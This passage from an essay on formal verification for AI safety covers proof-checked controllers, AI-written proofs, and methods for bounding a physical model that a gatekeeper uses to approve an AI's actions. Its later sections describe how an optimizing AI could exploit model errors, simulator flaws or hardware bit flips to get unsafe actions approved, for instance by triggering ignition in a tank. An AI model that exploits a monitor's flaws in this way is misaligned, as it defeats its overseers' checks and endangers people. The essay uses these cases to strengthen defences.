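Tucker's proof depended on his program being free of mistakes. Immler later wrote a solver that can certify Tucker's computations and proved the solver correct in Isabelle. Others still build on the underlying library. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) uses it to show that solutions of a standard epidemic model exist for all future time.

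### Neural networks as controllers

Neural networks are hard to analyse, but a proof can treat their outputs as suggestions. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a network that drives a car on a motorway. They modelled a single lane with one other car, ahead or behind, and derived conditions under which the two never collide, however long the trip. The other car may brake or accelerate at any time within known limits, and the reaction time and braking force of the network's car may vary.

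One can use such conditions to override an unsafe action. Since a network often ranks several actions, one can also let it take the highest-ranked action that passes. The most demanding option is to prove that the network never chooses an action that fails. A simplified car shows what this requires. If its position is p and the network sets its velocity to N(p) for up to T seconds, the car stays at positive positions provided that

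p + T·N(p) > 0 for every p > 0.

Software has to prove this for infinitely many positions, which takes a lot of computation. But the network can then drive without a monitor checking its decisions.

When Prebet and colleagues applied this method to two trained networks, both failed in many situations, partly because the simulator used for training did not match the written specification of how the cars behave. They tried to correct the mismatch but still found many unsafe choices, which they attribute to problems in the training environment. A network can learn to exploit a simulator's version of physics without anyone intending it, just as an untrusted AI might exploit a flawed world model.

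### Proofs written by AI

Proofs in KeYmaera X have usually required an expert. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could replace the expert on five difficult problems. The problems concerned predator and prey populations, a train with air brakes, the temperature of a chemical reaction, the cooling of a nuclear power plant, and an oscillating system.

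GPT-5 analysed each problem and proposed a proof, which KeYmaera X tried to run. If the proof failed, GPT-5 wrote a summary of what it had learned and tried again. It proved all five within eight runs and a budget of $24. KeYmaera X's own automatic methods proved none of them, and GPT-5 proved only two when given a full list of its past attempts instead of a summary. The cooling problem had taken a human expert about three days. In a harder test, GPT-5 had to work out the safe range of control decisions itself, and it succeeded on four of the five problems.

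The chemical problem is closer to the report's sealed tank than the verified constant-temperature reactors are, because its proof must show that the temperature stays safe however many times the system switches between control modes. Expert labour is therefore becoming a smaller obstacle, especially as GPT-5 dates from 2025. KeYmaera X checked every step, which matters because earlier versions of many techniques for such proofs were unsound, according to *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022).

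The predator and prey problem shows what a valid proof can still miss. A forest department has to keep both populations above fixed minimums, and it may add animals at unpredictable intervals. With x prey and y predators, the model is

x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = dxy − gy.

Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. If neither population starts above these values, the department can add exactly enough animals to reach them, and the populations then stay constant until its next chance to act. GPT-5's 49-line proof formalizes this strategy. In a real forest, the department could not count the animals exactly or release a fraction of an animal. A small error would set the populations cycling around the balance point, and they would drop below a minimum that lay just under it. The proof is correct, and Kabra and colleagues chose the problem to test theorem proving, but a safety specification for a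 real forest would have to require a strategy that tolerates errors.

### When the hardware departs from its digital model

All these controllers and monitors run on chips, and a proof about a program assumes that the chip's behavior matches its digital description. Researchers have verified digital circuits since the early 1980s. Chip makers invested heavily in such methods after 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly. That fault was in the chip's logic, so a proof about the logic can catch it, but physical failures in a chip are harder to catch this way.

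In the digital model of a memory chip, a stored bit keeps its value until the program writes a new one. The physical chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, typically tens of thousands of electrons. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to restore it many times a second. Activity in one row of cells can disturb the charge in the next and flip its bits, an effect that Rowhammer exploits. Stray radiation can also flip bits. Disturbance between rows worsened as manufacturers packed the cells more tightly, and attackers found ways around several early remedies.

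In a more accurate model, a bit would keep its value if neighbouring rows are activated no more than a certain number of times between refreshes. A proof could use this rule, and a counter on the chip could enforce the limit, much as ModelPlex enforces the limits on a water tank. But engineers would have to measure this limit for each type of chip, and it can fall with temperature, age or a new pattern of use.

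A single flipped bit could undermine the braking proof. If it changed the stored braking power from 5 m/s² (0101 in binary) to 13 m/s² (1101), the monitor would let the car accelerate with the obstacle only 18 metres away, when it needs 42.8 metres.

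## Ways to prove safety without complete foundations

A safety proof is possible even though nobody has derived freezing from the motion of molecules or proved that the Standard Model exists mathematically. It can assume the engineering equations, impose a smallest length, allow for a range of behaviours or probabilities, rely on conservation laws, or verify a simple model against a more detailed one. Each method avoids a particular gap in the foundations but still depends on measurements. Those measurements are much harder to rely on when an AI is searching for errors in the physical model.

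### Conditional theorems

The simplest method is to assume the equations that engineers already use and prove what follows from them. Suppose the chemical tank contains only gas, at 8 bar and at least 400 K (127°C), and an AI wants to run the heater for an hour. A proof could start from these hypotheses:

- The heater supplies at most 1.5 kW, and no heat crosses the tank's insulation.
- The reaction can release at most 2 MJ in total.
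- Warming the gas and the steel around it by 1 K takes at least 100 kJ.
- The gas and the steel always have the same temperature.
- The pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature.

In an hour the heater supplies at most 5.4 MJ. Together with the 2 MJ from the reaction, this can warm the tank by at most 74 K, so the pressure is at most 8 × (1 + 74/400) = 9.48 bar. The proof doesn't depend on whether anyone has derived the gas law from Newton's laws for the molecules.

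Such assumptions are safer as hypotheses of one theorem than as Lean axioms, because contradictory axioms make every statement provable, and even two reasonable approximations can contradict each other. Suppose one engineer declares as an axiom that the heat capacity of steel is the same at every temperature, and another declares the values from a table, 0.45 kJ/(kg·K) at 300 K and 0.52 kJ/(kg·K) at 500 K. Together these imply 0.45 = 0.52, and so 0 = 0.07. Multiplying both sides by a suitable number then proves that any quantity, such as the pressure in the tank, equals zero.

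If the engineers write the same statements as hypotheses, the contradiction affects only a theorem that assumes both, which nobody could apply to a real tank because the two can't both be true. Krippendorf and colleagues add that a theorem stated with hypotheses can be reused for every model that satisfies them, and that its consequences can be proved separately from the question of whether any such model exists. In this case, a tank that stays at 400 K with the heater off and no reaction satisfies all five hypotheses, so they don't contradict one another.

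The gatekeeper must fix the permitted hypotheses in advance, or the AI could assume that the pressure stays below 10 bar. People then have to judge whether each hypothesis is true of the actual tank, and critics argue that most of the risk lies there. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its software fail. But according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. A conditional theorem about the landing itself could cover some of the other 80 per cent, but only by turning each physical risk into a hypothesis that somebody has to test.

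### Cutoffs as definitions

When nobody has proved that a theory's equations have solutions, one can put a simpler theory in their place. Take the flow of heat through the tank's steel wall. (Its equation is well understood, so this is only an illustration.) Divide the wall into slices of thickness h, and let uᵢ be the temperature of slice i. If κ measures how quickly steel conducts heat, the slices obey

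uᵢ′ = κ(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)/h².

The model is a finite list of temperatures with a Lipschitz rate of change, so Picard–Lindelöf guarantees a unique solution. A safety proof can be equally short. Whenever the hottest slice is an inner one, it has no hotter neighbour and can't warm up, so the wall never gets hotter than its highest starting temperature or the highest temperature reached at its surfaces, whichever is greater.

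In this example one can also prove a bound on the difference between the sliced model's solution and the continuous equation's. If M is the largest size of the fourth derivative of the temperature across the wall, the two differ after time t by at most κtMh²/12, so halving the slice thickness h cuts the bound to a quarter. In the original plan for ARIA, Dalrymple asked whether a proof system could use certified error bounds like this one for numerical solutions in general. Nobody has a general bound for turbulent liquids.

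One can compare the slices directly with thermometer readings instead of with the continuous equation, which is also an approximation because steel consists of atoms. By the same reasoning, a proof could start from a lattice version of the strong force before anyone has constructed the continuum limit. It is easy to prove that the lattice version exists, and the remaining uncertainty is how closely it matches the world.

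The drawback is that the model omits anything smaller than the cutoff. If the slices are 1 millimetre thick, the model can't represent a crack 0.1 millimetres wide, so a proof that the wall holds leaves out a common way for steel to fail. A good check is to prove safety for every slice thickness below some value, because a result that holds at only one thickness may be an artifact of the grid. This check wouldn't reveal the crack, though, because the equation for heat flow doesn't include cracks at any thickness.

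A specification can also use an energy limit as a cutoff by forbidding the AI to produce collisions above the tested range of about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Omohundro suggests calculating how much time and energy an AI would need to leave that range. The Large Hadron Collider exceeds the limit about a hundredfold, but it needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets. Some cosmic rays also exceed it, and physicists have detected one at 3.2 × 10²⁰ electronvolts. The rule can therefore restrict what the AI does, but the proof can't assume that such particles never arrive.

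### Enclosures

Engineers know most equations only approximately. An enclosure allows for this by replacing an exact law with a range. If a model gives the rate of change as f(x), and the true rate never differs from it by more than d, then every real trajectory satisfies

f(x) − d ≤ x′ ≤ f(x) + d.

The proof has to show that the reachable set under this condition contains no harmful states. It then covers the real system even if nobody knows the exact law, and it also covers equations with several solutions, because all of them lie in the reachable set.

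For the tank, suppose the gauge is accurate to 0.05 bar, and the ratio of pressure to temperature can rise by up to 2 per cent as the gas warms. The highest possible pressure is then 8.05 × 1.185 × 1.02, or about 9.73 bar, which is still safe.

Careless calculation can make an enclosure far too wide. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a program that treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. Dividing the range of x into ten pieces narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. But dividing the ranges of six variables into ten pieces each produces a million combinations. Better methods keep track of how the variables are related, and Omohundro expects AI theorem provers to find much tighter bounds.

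Even when the calculation is perfect, a wide enclosure leads the gatekeeper to reject actions that would have been safe. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states this as a theorem about safeguards whose only information about the world comes from observations. Among safeguards that never wrongly accept an action, the most permissive one accepts an action only if it is acceptable in every possible world that matches the observations, so adding possible worlds can only reduce the number of actions it accepts. Engineers are therefore tempted to make the enclosure too narrow.

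The hardest part is justifying d. If no error exceeds 2 per cent in 1,000 tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of runs will exceed that level, provided the tests resemble actual use. But the proof treats d as an absolute limit, and experiments alone can show only that larger errors are rare.

### Imprecise probability

An enclosure doesn't distinguish a likely event from a very unlikely one, so it can't prove that a harm is possible but rare. Ordinary probability can, but it needs an exact distribution. Imprecise probability uses a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, and proves a bound that holds for all of them.

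*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) introduces the idea with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Most people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also rather bet on red than on blue. No single distribution justifies both preferences, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3.

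This is why Dalrymple and colleagues propose world models that return sets of distributions. In the original plan, Dalrymple's basic reason is that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one. In the current plan, Ammann lists imprecise probabilistic models among the kinds of system that formal verification should expand to cover.

Liell-Cock and Staton apply the method to a robot that has to advance two places. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the probability that the robot reaches its goal in two moves is between 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.9² = 0.81. A safety proof would use whichever end of the range is worse.

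Credal sets are especially useful when nobody knows whether failures are connected. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Suppose each of the tank's two relief valves sticks at most 1 time in 100. If the valves fail independently, both stick at most 1 time in 10,000. But if the same corrosion could jam both, the only safe bound is 1 in 100. A credal set that includes every possible connection between the failures gives this weaker bound automatically.

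Calculating an exact answer with k unknown probabilities may require checking 2^k extreme cases, which is more than a billion when k is 30. Interval arithmetic is faster but less precise. For example, the probability that the robot has moved exactly one place lies between 0.18 and 0.48, but simple interval arithmetic gives 0.12 to 0.72 because it treats the chances of success and failure as unrelated.

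A model that mixes chance with unknown choices also has to specify what each choice can depend on. Suppose a plant flips a fair coin to decide which of two valves to inspect, and an attacker sabotages one of them. If the attacker has to choose before the flip, the inspection misses the sabotage half the time. If the attacker sees the coin first, they can sabotage the other valve, and the inspection always misses it. *noDice* (2026), which describes a programming language for such problems, warns that if a language combines the two kinds of uncertainty naively, the meaning of a program can depend on how its steps are grouped. Liell-Cock and Staton give each unknown a name and settle its value independently of the others. That suits a fixed but unknown failure rate but not an attacker who can watch the coin, so a safety proof should assume that the attacker sees everything.

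A credal set can also be wrong, since the robot's true chance of success might lie outside it, at 0.5. In August 2024 the mathematician Jobst Heitzig raised the general problem in reply to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024). He wrote that if all models are wrong to some extent, it is unclear what the "guarantee" guarantees. He also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique events such as existential catastrophes, and thought worst-case reasoning was more natural for guarantees.

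One way to prove safety without complete foundations is to use a model that allows a range of behaviors. A model that predicts a tank's pressure will be exactly 9.48 bar is almost certainly wrong, but one that allows any pressure up to 9.73 bar may be right. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if the real tank behaves in a way the model allows, and the probability that it behaves in some other way is at most δ. The overall probability of harm is then at most ε + δ. If δ is one in a thousand, reducing ε from a millionth to a billionth barely lowers this bound.

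No proof can supply δ. Engineers can estimate it for a common type of tank from the record of similar tanks. Heitzig's objection is strongest for the unique events that worry him, because they have no such record and δ is little more than an opinion.

### Conservation laws and other absolute limits

Some bounds hold however a machine works inside. Lifting a mass m to a height h takes energy mgh, where g is 9.81 m/s². If a 1 kg object has 100 J available, then

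h ≤ 100/(1 × 9.81) = 10.2 metres.

This is true whether the object contains a spring, a motor, an explosive or a mechanism nobody has thought of, and it stays true however much time passes. As with the weight on a spring, the proof doesn't have to predict the motion.

The tank's second hypothesis is a limit of this kind. The amount of reactant and its measured reaction energy limit the heat to 2 MJ, so the proof doesn't require knowing how fast the reaction runs or by what steps.

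The proof does need a complete account of the energy. A helium balloon with a total mass of 1 kg can rise for kilometres with no stored energy, because heavier air sinks to take its place. The object also has to stay in one piece. If it leaves nine-tenths of its mass on the ground, the same 100 J can lift the rest to 102 metres.

The speed of light gives another absolute limit. One idea from the discussion of Dickson's essay is "provably geofenced" AI hardware, which works only in a permitted area. If a chip answers a coded challenge within a millisecond, it can be at most 150 kilometres away, whatever software it runs, because the signal has to travel there and back. But the proof assumes that the secret key needed to answer has never left the chip.

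Other limits are too loose to help. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at room temperature, so limiting power also limits computation. But one watt would still allow 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second, far more than any existing chip achieves.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes building limits on speed, force and reach into a robot's hardware. A circuit breaker is the model for this, because it responds to the current and not to what the software intends. Young also argues that no specification can fully capture a concept like harm. In the paper's notation, if O is what really counts as harm and I is the specification, the information they share is strictly less than the uncertainty in O:

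I(O; I) < H(O).

Information theory alone proves only that it can't be greater. The strict inequality requires assuming that the specification always leaves some ambiguity, which is close to the conclusion. But the case for hardware limits doesn't depend on the strict inequality, because a limit on force works without a definition of harm.

Few harms can be defined by a limit on energy, force or speed. A 1 kg object with 100 J of kinetic energy moves at about 14 metres per second, fast enough to kill someone, and a limit low enough to prevent that would make most machines useless. Other harmful actions, such as opening the wrong valve or sending a false order, take hardly any energy. A harmful DNA sequence can have almost the same mass and chemical energy as a harmless one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about biological harm would require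 something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", though the number is rhetorical and AI may speed up that progress.

### Sound abstractions

Instead of testing a simple model directly, one can prove that it is a sound abstraction of a more detailed one. Let f take each detailed state x to the next one, let a(x) be the set of simple states that may represent x, and let g advance a set of simple states by one step. The proof has to show that, for every x,

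a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)).

In other words, running the detailed model for a step and then simplifying always gives a result that could also come from simplifying first and then running the simple model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this condition that includes probabilities.

Abstractions can be stacked. Suppose b simplifies the states further, and k advances the result in a way that is sound for g. Then

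b(a(f(x))) ⊆ b(g(a(x))) ⊆ k(b(a(x))),

so the simplest model is sound for the most detailed one. Different teams can therefore prove each level separately.

The tank example shows why this is useful. Its fourth hypothesis, that the gas and the steel have the same temperature, is false, because the heater and the reaction warm the gas first. A more detailed model gives them separate temperatures. Suppose the gas passes at least 300 watts to the steel for each degree of difference, and the reaction releases heat at no more than 1.5 kW. The heater and the reaction together then give the gas at most 3 kW. If the gas became 10 K hotter than the steel, it would lose at least 3 kW to the steel, which is at least as much as it receives, so the difference can't exceed 10 K.

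The one-temperature model is therefore a sound abstraction of the two-temperature model if it allows the gas to be up to 10 K hotter than the average. With the earlier allowances, the highest possible pressure is 8.05 × (1 + 84/400) × 1.02, or about 9.94 bar. The action is still provably safe, but the margin has fallen from 0.52 bar in the first calculation to 0.06 bar. A few more levels, each with its own allowance, could leave the gatekeeper unable to approve any useful action.

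This method still needs hypotheses, but it replaces a false one with two that engineers can check by measurement. The two-temperature model ignores hot spots within the gas, and a model with hot spots would ignore something else. Continuing down to fundamental law would require unproved links between levels, so the practical choice is to stop at a level where measurements are reliable.

An attacker may be able to act below that level. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program disturbs the electric charges that underlie a memory chip's digital logic.

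### When an optimizer searches for errors

The weakest hypothesis about the tank is now the limit on how fast the reaction releases heat. If the gas ignited and released all 2 MJ before the steel could absorb any, the gas would become about 400 K hotter, because a cubic metre of air at 8 bar and 400 K needs only about 5 kJ to warm by 1 K. The pressure would double to 16 bar. Ignition may never have happened in years of normal operation, so the hypothesis would look well supported. But an AI trying to burst the tank would look for a pattern of heating that caused ignition.

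Omohundro concludes that the accuracy a model needs depends on the strength of the adversary. Weak models often suffice against a typical human, but a powerful AI will look for the places where the model is wrong. Ordinary safety engineering seldom has to meet this standard. Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers usually argue that a system is safe under stated conditions and in its intended use, and don't address adversarial use.

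Suppose a model is badly wrong about one action in a million. It will almost certainly be right about an action chosen at random, but an AI that can recognise such errors and tries a million independent actions has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Low average error is therefore little protection against an AI that searches for errors, so the proof needs a limit on the largest error over every action the AI could take.

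*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that when an AI system's training or supervision relies on a second, flawed model, the main system becomes more likely to exploit that model as it gains computing power and information about it. An exploit is less likely when the main system's goal has little to do with the model's output. A gatekeeper is at greater risk because the AI can't act without its approval.

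An AI can exploit errors in the model without being hostile. Suppose it only wants to produce as much as possible, and hotter gas reacts faster. It will choose actions close to the pressure limit, and it will tend to favour those for which the model underestimates the pressure, because these look safe while allowing the most production. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same problem for specifications under the name of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks harm well in normal circumstances may stop doing so once an AI optimizes against it. They recommend specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. "Stay below 10 bar" is such a specification, but the AI's other goals, such as production, can still lead it to favour actions for which the model is wrong.

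Defenders can search for flaws too, and Dalrymple's original plan included AI that looks for the worst possible values of a model's unknowns. This works well for flaws within the model, such as an unsafe combination of heater setting and starting temperature. It can't find ignition in a model that leaves ignition out, so defenders also have to experiment on real tanks, ideally with an AI proposing the tests.

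Reducing the AI's options is more dependable. If the heater has ten fixed settings, engineers can test each one thoroughly, but if the AI can vary the power a thousand times a second, they can test only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. A runtime monitor helps with slow deviations from the model, but an ignition would be over before a valve could open.

### What each method takes from experiment

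The table lists what each method lets a proof do without and what measurements still have to provide.

| Method | What the proof can do without | What experiment has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional theorem | A derivation of the engineering equations | Evidence that the equations hold for this machine under these conditions |
| Cutoff | An existence proof for the continuous theory | Evidence that nothing smaller than the cutoff affects safety |
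| Enclosure | Exact equations with unique solutions | A limit on the largest error, including under unusual conditions |
| Imprecise probability | Exact odds | Ranges for the odds, and evidence for any claim that events are independent |
| Conservation law | Knowledge of the mechanism | Support for the law, and a complete account of what can enter or leave |
| Sound abstraction | Separate tests of the simple model | Evidence for the detailed model |

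Conservation laws need the least new evidence because physicists have tested them so widely. An inspector can also feasibly check that no energy enters a sealed tank unnoticed. Evidence for enclosures is much harder to get, because ordinary test runs, however many, don't reveal the largest error that a determined search could find. For the tank, the most useful experiment would be a deliberate attempt to ignite the gas.
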